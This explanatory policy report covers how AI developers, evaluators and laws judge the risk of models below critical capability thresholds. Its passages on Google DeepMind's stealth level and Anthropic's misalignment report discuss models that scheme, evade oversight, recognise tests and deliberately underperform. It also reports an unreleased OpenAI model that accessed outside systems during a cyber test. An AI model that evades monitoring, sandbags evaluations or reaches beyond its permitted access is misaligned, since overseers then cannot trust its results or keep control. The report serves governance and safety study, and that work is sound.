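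Monitoring works well for common harms. If criminals use a model for fraud 5,000 times a month, a monitor that catches only 1% of cases will still find about 50. For rare disasters, a clean record is very weak evidence of safety. Righetti estimated that the AI abilities in one bioterrorism scenario would add about one percentage point to the yearly chance of an epidemic. If a model added exactly that much risk, there would still be a 99% chance of a year without an epidemic it helped cause, compared with 100% for a harmless model. A quiet year therefore hardly helps to tell the two apart.

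To be 95% confident that the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by its model is below 1%, a developer would need about 300 years without one. For a limit of 1 in 10,000, it would need about 30,000 years. The Frontier Model Forum notes that there is typically too little warning before the most severe risks fully materialise.

A developer can learn more by counting attempts. Suppose 20 people a year use a model in serious attempts to make a biological weapon. A monitor that catches 80% of them would almost certainly find some, so a year with no detections would be good evidence that there were fewer than 20 attempts. But a monitor that catches 10% would have a 12% chance of finding none. The developer therefore needs to know the catch rate, which it could estimate by having testers pose as attackers. If people can run the model on their own computers, the developer can't monitor them.

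### What a developer would have to publish

An outsider would need different evidence for each argument:

| Argument | Evidence to publish |
|---|---|
| Comparable models are available | Results for both models on the same tests, with equal elicitation; tests of the other model's safeguards; whether anyone could withdraw it; the added risk over both a fixed and a moving baseline |
| The model is far behind the frontier | Its scores beside those of reference models from a fixed date; evidence that those models posed acceptable risk; any specialised training |
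| Ordinary safeguards are enough | How often skilled testers got past them, including with repeated attempts, and how quickly the company stopped the testers |
| Few people have access | How many users there are and how the developer vets them; how it protects the weights; what it will reassess before widening access |
| There have been no serious incidents | How much use the company monitored; the monitor's measured catch rate; the number of attempts it found, including failed ones |

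Developers can already do some of this. A company that follows METR's template would publish its scores with each release, and give an outside auditor its scores and forecasts every three to six months. Meta promises to publish results for comparable models beside its own, although it may redact sensitive details. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* bases its baseline without AI on historical frequencies, case studies and incident reports, which outsiders can check. But according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with existing tools and other models.

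## Do lower tiers and precautionary treatment close the gap?

If a developer can't justify the risk from a model just below a critical capability level (CCL), it can change its rules so that the model still gets safeguards. It could add a lower level with lighter requirements or, as a precaution, treat a model as having reached the CCL whenever tests leave serious doubt. Google DeepMind has done both, and Anthropic has taken the precautionary approach with some of its most capable models.

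### The two tracked levels

In April 2026, Google DeepMind added two tracked capability levels (TCLs) to cover harm that is significant but not severe. A TCL has its own requirements, unlike an alert threshold, which only signals that a critical capability level (CCL) may be near.

A model reaches the TCL for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons if it helps people with low to medium resources enough to create a "material risk" of attacks that could do significant harm. The CBRN CCL covers the same people and kind of scenario, but requires additional expected harm on a severe scale. For example, a model that helps someone release a toxic chemical in one building might reach the TCL, while a model that helps someone start an epidemic might reach the CCL.

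The other TCL covers stealth and situational awareness, the two abilities in Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A model reaches it if, without extra safeguards, Google DeepMind "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". The nearest CCLs are the two for machine learning research, but they measure how far a model speeds up or automates AI development. A model could be very good at hiding its actions without speeding up research.

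This TCL also sets a lower bar for stealth than the safety case did. In 2025, Google DeepMind's researchers assumed that a scheming model would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans to cause severe harm. To reach the TCL, a model only has to be able to get around "basic oversight mechanisms".

| | TCL | CCL |
|---|---|---|
| Alert threshold to give early warning | No | Yes |
| Assessment of the risk that remains after safeguards | Yes | Yes |
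| Safety case | No | Yes |
| Security for the model's weights | Whatever the company judges adequate | A recommended level for each CCL |
| Internal approval before external release | Yes | Yes |
| Internal approval before high-risk internal use | Only for the stealth TCL | Only for the machine learning research CCLs |

If Larch, the imaginary new model, reached the CBRN TCL, Google DeepMind would have to develop safeguards, test them and judge that the remaining risk was acceptable. But it wouldn't have to write the structured argument required for a CCL.

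The stealth TCL requires periodic assessments of both internal and external use. If internal use looks too risky, Google DeepMind will add safeguards, such as monitoring the model's written reasoning. It may also accept the model if it judges the model very unlikely to have tendencies that would lead to significant harm. Unlike an inability argument, this judgement depends on what the model tends to do, so the evidence for it is weaker if the model can recognise tests.

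In a review of *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a member of GovAI welcomed the TCLs and suggested that other companies consider something similar. Earlier versions had tied safeguards mainly to CCLs, so the company might have waited to apply them until a model could contribute to severe harm.

The reviewer criticized Google DeepMind for, among other things, not explaining how significant CBRN harm differs from severe harm in practice. Suppose Larch could help someone carry out an attack that would kill 40 people. Larch might need a safety case if staff consider 40 deaths severe, but it wouldn't if they consider them only significant.

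The reviewer also found the stealth TCL vague and couldn't tell which tests would determine whether a model had reached it, although it was "arguably the most important TCL to get right". The reviewer thought Google DeepMind could have done more to justify its choice of levels.

### What a lower tier gains

Google DeepMind now deems a model acceptable if it reaches neither a CCL nor a TCL. The company must still explain why a model just below a TCL is acceptable, and a third, lower level would raise the same question. Adding levels resolves this only if the company can show that the risk below the lowest one is small enough to accept.

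Even so, a lower level can reduce the risk that a developer accepts without examining it. Suppose a model at the CBRN CCL would add an average of 300 deaths a year without safeguards, and a model at the TCL would add 30. With only the CCL, the developer could accept a model that would add 290 deaths a year without assessing its safeguards. With the TCL as well, it could do this only for models that would add fewer than 30. This cuts the possible harm from unassessed models by about nine-tenths, although nobody has shown that 30 deaths a year are acceptable.

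At a TCL, Google DeepMind may also consider factors that capability tests don't measure, such as how widely it will release the model, how well the safeguards work and how often people attempt this kind of misuse.

However, this helps only in domains that have a TCL. The cyber domain has none, so if Larch almost reached the cyber CCL, the framework would require a response plan but not an assessment of the remaining risk.

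*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* proposes a different kind of lower level. No developer can ethically test whether its model could help someone make and use a new biological weapon. To conclude that a model has reached a threshold defined by that ability, a developer needs evidence about almost the whole process, but it can conclude that the model hasn't by pointing to one step where the model's help is missing or uncertain. This makes a finding that the model is below the threshold more likely, even if everyone is acting in good faith.

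The proposal keeps the highest thresholds but adds warning levels based on results a developer can measure. For example, a developer might commit to extra safeguards if a model halves the time novices need to plan a laboratory procedure. Partial evidence would then count in favour of caution, and the developer would have less room to change its mind after seeing the results.

Google DeepMind's CBRN TCL doesn't have this advantage, because it still depends on an estimate of real-world harm. A measured trigger would be easier to apply, but someone would have to explain why it should be set at halving the time rather than cutting it by a third, which again requires a view about how much risk is acceptable.

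### Why OpenAI removed its lower tiers

In April 2025, by contrast, OpenAI removed the "low" and "medium" risk levels from its framework and kept only High and Critical. Under the 2023 version, the company could deploy a model only if its risk after safeguards was "medium" or lower, and could develop it further only if that risk was "high" or lower.

OpenAI said the lower levels "were not operationally involved in the execution of our Preparedness work". It said in its announcement that each of the two remaining thresholds corresponded to specific commitments. It also wanted the framework to focus on the most severe risks, and said its other safety work covered many smaller harms.

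This is a good reason to remove a level that changes nothing. If a company can release a medium-level model with the same safeguards as a low-level one, its staff gain little from deciding exactly when a model moved from low to medium. The reason doesn't apply to Google DeepMind's TCLs, though, because each one triggers an assessment and, where necessary, safeguards.

OpenAI also used "medium" as a limit on the risk that remained after safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing high-risk models with appropriate safeguards, whereas it had previously ruled out releasing anything above medium risk. The change is smaller than it sounds, because the old limit applied to risk after safeguards, while the new High threshold describes a model's abilities. A model that was dangerous without safeguards but posed only medium risk with them could have qualified for release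 under either policy.

However, OpenAI no longer has a named limit on residual risk. It now requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and its leaders decide what is sufficient, advised by an internal Safety Advisory Group. This group may recommend no further action if a model's automated test results stay below the levels that would suggest it has reached High.

OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion under the framework. *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (Axios, 2025) reports that OpenAI's recent models had already reached medium risk in that category. OpenAI explained that persuasion didn't meet its criteria for severe harm and that many of the problems needed solutions across society. It still restricts the use of its products for political campaigning and investigates influence operations, but outsiders can no longer use the framework's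 levels to compare this risk across models.

### When a developer can't rule it out

A developer normally asks whether the evidence shows that a model has reached a threshold. Under a precautionary rule, it asks whether the evidence rules this out. If there is still a 12% chance after testing that Larch has reached the cyber CCL, Google DeepMind would probably conclude under the normal approach that Larch is below the level, but under a precautionary rule it might add safeguards because 12% is too high to dismiss.

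No test can reduce to zero the chance that a model has reached a critical capability level (CCL), so "cannot rule out" needs a cut-off too. One company might consider a CCL ruled out at a 5% chance, and another at 1%. Unless they state their figures, they can make different decisions from the same evidence while using the same words.

Precaution is a good way to handle uncertainty about whether a model has reached a critical capability level (CCL), but it doesn't explain why a model below the level is acceptable. Suppose Google DeepMind knew that Larch was slightly below the cyber CCL. It could then rule out that Larch had reached the level, so a precautionary rule wouldn't require safeguards, even if Larch posed nearly as much risk as a model at the level.

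Tests are rarely precise enough to rule out that a model very close to a CCL has reached it, and a developer that is honest about its uncertainty will usually have to admit this. Precaution therefore covers many of the models for which the acceptance rule is weakest. It doesn't cover a model that is clearly below the level but adds risk because a huge number of people use it or because it helps with many smaller crimes.

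### Claude Opus 4

The best-known precautionary decision is Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4 with AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections in May 2025. Its policy required these protections for a model that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to create or obtain CBRN weapons and use them. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could do this, but later explained that the model's improved test results meant it could no longer confidently rule this out.

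According to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025), the evidence included trials of how much the model could help people acquire a biological weapon, attempts by experts to get dangerous help from it, and long virology tasks. The company also tested whether the model could help someone evade the checks that DNA suppliers use to detect dangerous orders.

*How to solve AI biosecurity* reports that Opus 4 improved people's performance in the acquisition trials by a factor of 2.53. An improvement of this size would raise a score of 20 out of 100 to about 51. That is a large gain, but the score does not measure the probability that someone could make a working weapon.

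Soon after Opus 4's release, Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* asked whether the tests supported Anthropic's decision. Anthropic had described the decision as "precautionary and provisional", so the tests only had to create enough doubt about whether the model was below the threshold, not show that the model had crossed it.

Later evidence suggests the protections may have been unnecessary for some of the feared uses. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, which included Opus 4, found no clear benefit to novices on the main tasks, though it could have missed a modest one. But those results weren't available in May 2025, and given what Anthropic knew then, the decision was reasonable even if Opus 4 was below the threshold.

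Anthropic has since gone further. It found that Claude Mythos 5 had reached its threshold for known chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) but not the one for new weapons (CB-2), and it introduced protections for both. The proposal for intermediate warning levels treats this as a sign that thresholds alone no longer determine the safeguards. But it also points out that a company that adds protections at its own discretion, without a trigger set beforehand, has not committed to doing the same for the next model.

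The decision about a later model, Mythos 5.1, shows how hard it can be to rule out that a model has reached a threshold. A model reaches CB-2 if it can replace the very specialised expertise that a well-resourced team would otherwise need to design and use a new weapon. *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of the public evidence, agreed with Anthropic that Mythos 5.1 was unlikely to have reached CB-2. But it found that the conclusion relied too heavily on the subjective judgement of a few experts, and that one automated test might not have brought out the model's full ability.

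### OpenAI's biological forecasts and Astra

OpenAI's High threshold for biological and chemical weapons is similar to the one Anthropic applied to Opus 4. *AI and biological risk* describes both as the point at which a model can substantially help people such as science graduates create or obtain dangerous weapons, so the two companies' decisions are roughly comparable.

In April 2025, a month before Anthropic released Opus 4, OpenAI still judged that its most advanced models could not pose severe biological risks, even without safeguards. It had tested models on five stages of creating a biological threat, from the initial idea to release, and on using tools to order materials. But it wrote that it was "on the cusp" of systems that could create a meaningful risk of severe harm. *Bioweapons* reports that OpenAI announced in June that it expected its next generation of models to reach its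 High capability level.

In these months, OpenAI was therefore taking precautions for future models, while Anthropic was taking them for a model it was releasing. OpenAI's framework commits it to start work on safeguards when a model appears likely to cross a threshold, before it formally decides that the model has. This gives the company time to prepare, but the forecast alone doesn't protect anyone from a current model that is more capable than its tests indicated.

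In 2026, OpenAI faced a similar doubt about cyber attacks when it said that its Astra model might reach the Critical threshold. After more tests, it concluded in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that the model had reached it. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had the opposite outcome to Astra. Google DeepMind was unsure in 2025 whether the model had reached the CBRN CCL, then decided that it had not. Because the first round of tests was inconclusive for both models, a developer that assumed each was below its threshold until proven otherwise would have been right about Deep Think but wrong about Astra.

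### Gemini 4 Argon

Google DeepMind's October 2026 report on Gemini 4 Argon shows how the company now uses the two kinds of level together. For CBRN weapons, it assessed the model against both the CCL and the TCL, and considered whether the model recognised tests or deliberately underperformed. It also assessed the model against both kinds of level for loss of control over AI. For cyber attacks and manipulation, which have no TCLs, it used only the CCLs. The report also covers independent testing in all three misuse domains.

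The company found that AI had not significantly accelerated its research from end to end, which suggests that AI had not reached the CCL for accelerating research. People also remained involved in that research, which suggests that AI had not reached the CCL for automating it, because a model at that level could do all the work of a research team.

Google DeepMind has better evidence for these two levels than it can get for biological weapons. A model reaches the acceleration CCL only if people have already used it to speed up AI progress substantially, so the company can look for that speedup in its own progress. It also doesn't expect any other group to put much more effort into this research than it does. By contrast, an attacker may work much harder than the company's testers to get help with a weapon, and the company can't watch the attempt.

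However, the acceleration CCL can only be reached after research has accelerated. If Argon's successor doubled the speed of research within two months, Google DeepMind might not confirm this until the faster research had already produced another model.

The report also includes an overall assessment of loss-of-control risk and its key assumptions. This is closer to a justification than only reporting that a model has not reached any level, because readers can dispute an assumption and ask what would follow if it were false.

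Argon's safeguards include safety measures in training, interventions during use, monitoring after launch and action against accounts that break the rules. Google DeepMind evaluated how well its misuse safeguards covered cyber and CBRN requests. It also tested how well they withstood jailbreaks (attempts to get around safeguards) for cyber attacks and chemical and biological harm.

Google also initially gave Argon only to a select group of trusted cyber defenders, through its Fairwind Program, and let them use it without its usual guardrails (Kovacs, 2026, *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*). Google said that Argon had found a critical flaw in software that hospitals use around the world.

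With this kind of release, it matters less at first whether a model is slightly above or slightly below the cyber CCL. If only trusted defenders can use the model, its ability to find flaws is mostly useful either way. The distinction matters more when the company opens the model to everyone, because attackers can then use the same ability.

### What precaution costs

A precautionary rule will put safeguards on many models that don't need them. In the earlier example of 1,000 models, 760 tested negative, but 40 of those had crossed the CCL. If the developer treats all 760 as having crossed, 1 in 19 of the models it adds safeguards to will have needed them.

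Safeguards that would prevent all the harm are still worth their cost if an unprotected model over the CCL would do more than 19 times as much damage as one set of safeguards costs. That is very plausible for a model that could help to cause a pandemic, but less plausible for one whose worst likely effect is a modest increase in fraud.

The burden of a false alarm depends on what the threshold requires. OpenAI's 2025 framework requires the company to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. Wrongly treating a model as Critical could therefore burden the company much more than wrongly adding a filter at High. This gives the company a stronger reason to judge a model below Critical than to judge one below High, although wrongly judging a model below Critical would do the most harm.

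Safeguards also restrict useful work. Suppose people ask a model 10 million harmless biology questions and 200 dangerous ones each month. A filter that blocks 90% of the dangerous questions and 1% of the harmless ones would block 180 dangerous questions and 100,000 harmless ones. Many of the people affected might be students or researchers.

A developer can reduce this burden by making its safeguards narrow. Anthropic aimed its ASL-3 deployment measures at certain tasks related to CBRN weapons, so they shouldn't have affected most users. Giving vetted users fuller access, as Google did with Argon, also helps. But a hospital with one computer technician may find it harder to join such a programme than a large security company would, even though the hospital needs the help more.

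Precaution is also more disruptive when a developer has to improvise it. SecureBio wrote *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* after the public lost and then regained access to Anthropic's Fable model. The paper argues that developers and governments lack good ways to make such decisions deliberately. SecureBio expects improvisation to be more dangerous in biology than in cyber security, because biological abilities are harder to measure and a biological agent can spread by itself.

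The most serious long-term problem may be that, as models improve, a developer could become unable to show that any new model is below a threshold. The threshold then no longer separates models that need extra protection from those that don't, and the company has a reason to redefine it. Redefining it is sometimes justified. If trials show that a model's good answers don't help people in a laboratory, a threshold based on those answers is too low.

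But an outsider may be unable to tell whether a developer changed its criteria to correct them or because the change was convenient. Google DeepMind, for example, applied revised CBRN criteria to Gemini 3 Pro. The new criteria may well have been better, but the company changed them when the old ones had begun to require extra work.

A developer could make this easier to judge by deciding, before it tests the next model, what evidence would rule out a threshold. If it changes the threshold later, it could also report the new model's result under the old one. If Larch would have needed safeguards under last year's criteria but doesn't under this year's, the company would have to explain what it had learned about the risk since then.

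## Who can require a justification, and who can check it?

A developer that changes its thresholds decides how much to explain, unless someone can require more. Lawmakers in Europe, California and New York have started to require more, and some developers now let outsiders examine their reasoning. For Larch, the imaginary model below every critical capability level (CCL), a duty to explain is only useful if it applies to models that haven't reached a capability threshold.

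### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as help with biological weapons or loss of control over AI. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives them one way to comply. Its safety chapter covers models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations, regardless of their test results. Every frontier model of the time exceeded that amount, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025).

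Companies that sign the code commit to setting criteria for acceptable risk and using them when deciding whether to go ahead with a model, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. Under Measure 4.1, the developer must define measurable capability tiers for each of the main systemic risks, and it may add estimates of risk. At least one tier must be higher than the model has reached. The developer must also explain how it uses the tiers to judge whether a risk is acceptable, and justify why this approach keeps the risk acceptable. It must include a safety margin for problems such as weak elicitation.

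Google DeepMind's published framework contains an acceptance rule but not this kind of justification. To satisfy Measure 4.1 for cyber attacks, the company would need a measurable critical capability level and an argument that a model just below that level is safe enough.

The code doesn't set an acceptable level of risk, so a developer with a high tolerance could try to justify high tiers. But it would have to give its reasons to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. According to the law firm BCLP, signatories must send the office a Safety and Security Model Report before they place a model on the market. In it, they must justify in detail why the model's risks are acceptable and describe the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. Google DeepMind would have to submit this report for Larch even if Larch were below every CCL.

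Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the code in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act in some other way. The rules took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission's enforcement powers were not due to start until 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). These include the powers to request information, demand access to a model and recall it.

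The public sees much less than the AI Office does. Signatories need to publish only summaries of their frameworks and model reports, and only where this helps to assess or reduce systemic risk. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how its practices fit the code and California's law (OpenAI, 2026). The framework covers models that meet the legal definitions, which depend on computing power, so it includes models below the company's own High threshold.

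Anthropic also wrote a separate compliance framework. Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, called it weaker than Anthropic's main policy and said it has no binding provisions on internal use. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the framework as necessary for flexibility.

Google DeepMind kept a single framework. It added its acceptance rule in September 2025, two months after the EU published the code. The last step of its current process is a "risk acceptance determination", which is almost the code's own phrase, so the rule may be partly a response to the code. The AI Office may have the justification that should accompany the rule, but outsiders can't tell whether one exists.

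### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and TensorFeed notes that the heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they define and assess thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The law counts an incident as catastrophic if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. It doesn't set a limit on how likely such an incident may be.

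SB 53 requires developers to disclose their approach to thresholds but not to justify the thresholds they choose. A company could probably comply by writing that its experts set them by judgement. If a company materially changes its framework, however, it must publish a justification within 30 days. Google DeepMind would therefore have to give reasons if it raised its cyber CCL next year, even though the law never required it to justify the original level.

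Large developers must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment with each new frontier model, even if the model is below every threshold. Larch's summary might contain little more than the finding that the model reached no CCL. But the law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a company would take a legal risk by calling a model safe when its own estimates suggested otherwise.

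New York nearly went further. In June 2025 its legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have banned developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The ban applied to every model the act covered, so developers would have had to defend models below the threshold too. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing amendments that dropped the ban and brought the text close to California's SB 53. The amended act is due to take effect in January 2027. Like SB 53, it requires developers to disclose how they handle thresholds but not to show that the thresholds are low enough.

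### Reports on overall risk

Anthropic's Risk Reports cover the total risk from its models, whether or not the models have crossed a threshold. The practice began in 2025 with a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4. Anthropic had decided that the model was below the relevant threshold, and its policy didn't require a report.

Anthropic wrote another report for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. It said it was becoming harder to rule out with confidence that a model had reached the threshold, and that doing so required more subjective assessments than it would like. Later that month, it made regular reports part of its policy.

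The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) rests on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably prevent known misalignment from causing catastrophe. The report therefore combines an inability argument with evidence about how the models tend to behave and how well people monitor them.

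This kind of argument can still hold if one of its claims fails. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has strong covert abilities, a 5% chance that it is severely misaligned and a 30% chance that safeguards would fail. The chance of all three is 0.3%. If the company then learns that the model has the abilities, the combined chance rises to 1.5%, which may still be tolerable. But a model with those abilities could also hide its misalignment and evade monitoring more easily. If the other two chances therefore rise to 10% and 60%, the combined chance is 6%, 20 times the original figure.

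Risk Reports can also reveal risk that a change of threshold would otherwise hide. Anthropic's threshold for new biological and chemical weapons used to cover models that could "significantly help" attackers, but it now covers only models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic acknowledges in its August report that its models may give relevant attackers significant uplift, although they don't meet the new threshold. Under a rule like Google DeepMind's, the new wording alone would have made such models acceptable, but Anthropic still has to report on the risk they pose.

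### What METR found

In its February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Most of the company's autonomy tests had become too easy for the model, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. The survey asked whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 thought the model met the threshold.

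METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* agreed that the risk was very low, but found that Anthropic's evidence didn't establish this. In Anthropic's survey of 16 staff, the most reassuring answer available was that the chance was below 50%, so the result would have looked the same whether all 16 had put it at 40% or at 1%. Anthropic also told staff in the survey that it would help to rule the threshold in or out, and asked about abilities "we don't expect to see".

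Five of the 16 had initially given less reassuring answers, and Anthropic contacted them to clarify. One of the five never directly answered the question, but the company counted that person as a no. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed the five hard, but warned that people may feel more pressure to give a low-risk answer in conversation than in a survey.

METR also thought Anthropic had ruled out too little. AI that did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people chose the direction would not fully automate research, but it might still speed it up enormously. Anthropic's threshold covers AI that doubles the pace of progress, but the report's argument addressed only full automation.

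Even a threshold at double the normal pace of progress leaves a lot of acceleration below it. Anthropic's policy gives an example in which a normal year of progress is equivalent to a ninefold increase in computing power. Doubling the pace would mean an 81-fold increase in a year. A model that sped progress up to 1.8 times the normal pace would be below the threshold, but the year's progress would still be equivalent to about a 52-fold increase.

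METR sent its objections to Anthropic before publication and expected the company to correct the survey result. METR (2026) published its original review alongside a version that assumed the correction, and recommended that readers use the original. METR accepted the Risk Report's conclusion, but the report alone would probably not have persuaded it. It relied largely on other evidence, including its own tests and months of public use without credible reports that Opus 4.6 had automated a dangerous field.

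METR has since reviewed two sections of the August report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was fairly light and based only on the company's internal version. METR's November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on much more private data. In it, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

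METR could reach both conclusions because Anthropic had made a separate argument about risk. If a developer's only argument is that its model is below a threshold, a reviewer who doubts this has no other reason to accept the model.

### When outside review is compulsory

Anthropic invited most of these reviews voluntarily. It must get a full outside review only if a report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version leaves out so much that readers can't judge the conclusion. A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the threshold for automated AI research. So Anthropic must write about models below the threshold but doesn't have to get a full outside review of that work, and it decides when a model has crossed the threshold.

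That moment may be close. Anthropic wrote in a filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatically faster progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks the company has already met it. Cotra works at METR but took no part in its investigation of Anthropic and didn't see the private evidence.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps to oversee Anthropic, can also request a review, whatever the model's abilities, but The Next Web reported that it had not done so. If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models already pose similar risks, the trust and the board must both approve the report. Anthropic also has to show the unredacted version to at least 200 employees, who can object if they think the public version is misleading.

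### OpenAI's safety cases

OpenAI introduced safety cases in November 2026, together with a review before a model moves from research to use by staff and another before its release. In August, the company had paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run after an unreleased model accessed outside systems during a cyber test, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026).

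Any model OpenAI releases has to pass through these stages, so the reviews should cover models below its thresholds. It isn't clear whether the safety cases will. If OpenAI ties them to its High and Critical thresholds, as its 2025 framework does with safeguards, a model just below High could pass a review without a written argument that its risk is acceptable. Sub-threshold models will also need a written argument if OpenAI follows its September proposal for documenting the safety of training runs.

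### What a reviewer needs, and what developers withhold

An outsider who wanted to check whether Larch is acceptable would need to see more than its test scores:

| Evidence | What a reviewer could check | Why the developer might withhold it |
|---|---|---|
| The risk model | Which attackers and methods it includes, and what its estimates assume | A detailed path to a biological attack could help an attacker |
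| The test methods | Whether the tasks measure the right ability, and how staff scored them | Published questions can end up in training data and spoil the test |
| The elicitation effort | Which tools, how many attempts and how much further training the testers used | Competitors could copy the techniques |
| The reasons for the line | How much risk the company accepts, and why it put the threshold where it did | These contain few dangerous details or trade secrets, but could embarrass the company |

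The review of Google DeepMind's scheming case showed how much outsiders can find when a company publishes its argument in detail. METR's reviews showed that small details can change what a result means. METR learned the exact title and framing of Anthropic's survey only through private correspondence.

Anthropic allows itself to redact material for legal reasons, to protect intellectual property or privacy, and to prevent harm to the public. These are legitimate grounds, but they can allow the company to remove a lot. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers, which would be a safety concern. METR could still publish its main conclusions, and it listed the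 important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss.

For this reason, most proposals would give a few trusted people private access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that a team from METR would have access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff received company equipment and a workspace, and that Anthropic can still require some redactions. Anthropic also wants evaluators who own none of its shares and understand how tests can mislead.

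Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for this level of access because outsiders have often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. A model could do serious damage inside the company before then, and the danger depends partly on the company's controls. For Larch, an embedded evaluator could check whether its testers had given up too early, or whether staff had quietly changed an alert threshold.

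OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements but argued that they fell short of chief executive Sam Altman's pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees. Google has also allowed some outside scrutiny, taking part with Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI in a pilot that assessed misalignment risks from AI agents the companies use internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes the pilot. But *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* points out that the company promises in its framework to involve outsiders only "as needed", without explaining when that would be or what they would see.

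A weakness of private access is that the company chooses its reviewers and can stop inviting them. Anthropic also had the right to veto METR's reviews of the February report and of the August section on misalignment, though it did not use it. METR's terms for its November reviews describe only a right to redact. Legislation could make reviewers more independent. OpenAI supports two California bills, one to create a system for independent safety assessments and one to set standards for AI auditors.

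### Which arrangements reach a sub-threshold model

| Arrangement | When it applies | Must the developer justify accepting a sub-threshold model? |
|---|---|---|
| EU code, Measure 4.1 | Large training run, if the developer has signed | Yes, to the AI Office |
| SB 53 | Very large training run; main duties only for large companies | No, it must only describe its approach and summarise its assessment |
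| RAISE Act, as amended | Similar to SB 53, from 2027 | No |
| Anthropic's Risk Reports | Any publicly deployed model, and some internal ones | Yes, in public, with redactions |
| Anthropic's compulsory outside review | Highly capable model and a heavily redacted report | No |
| OpenAI's safety cases | Unclear for models below High | Unclear |
| Google DeepMind's safety cases | Model has reached a CCL | No |

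The arrangements that cover Larch apply because of its size or its release. Google DeepMind has signed the EU code, so the AI Office can require a justification for Larch that the company's own framework doesn't require. It is harder to say whether the office will reject a weak justification, because the code sets no numerical limit to compare it with.

Computing power won't always be a good trigger, though. In a proposal for US legislation, Anthropic (2026) suggests covering developers that train models with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations and have large AI revenues or research budgets. It adds that dangerous models may become cheaper to train, so lawmakers might later want a threshold based on capabilities. Adding one would close a loophole by bringing small but dangerous models within the law, but if it replaced the compute threshold, developers would no longer have to explain why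 a large model just below the new threshold was safe enough.
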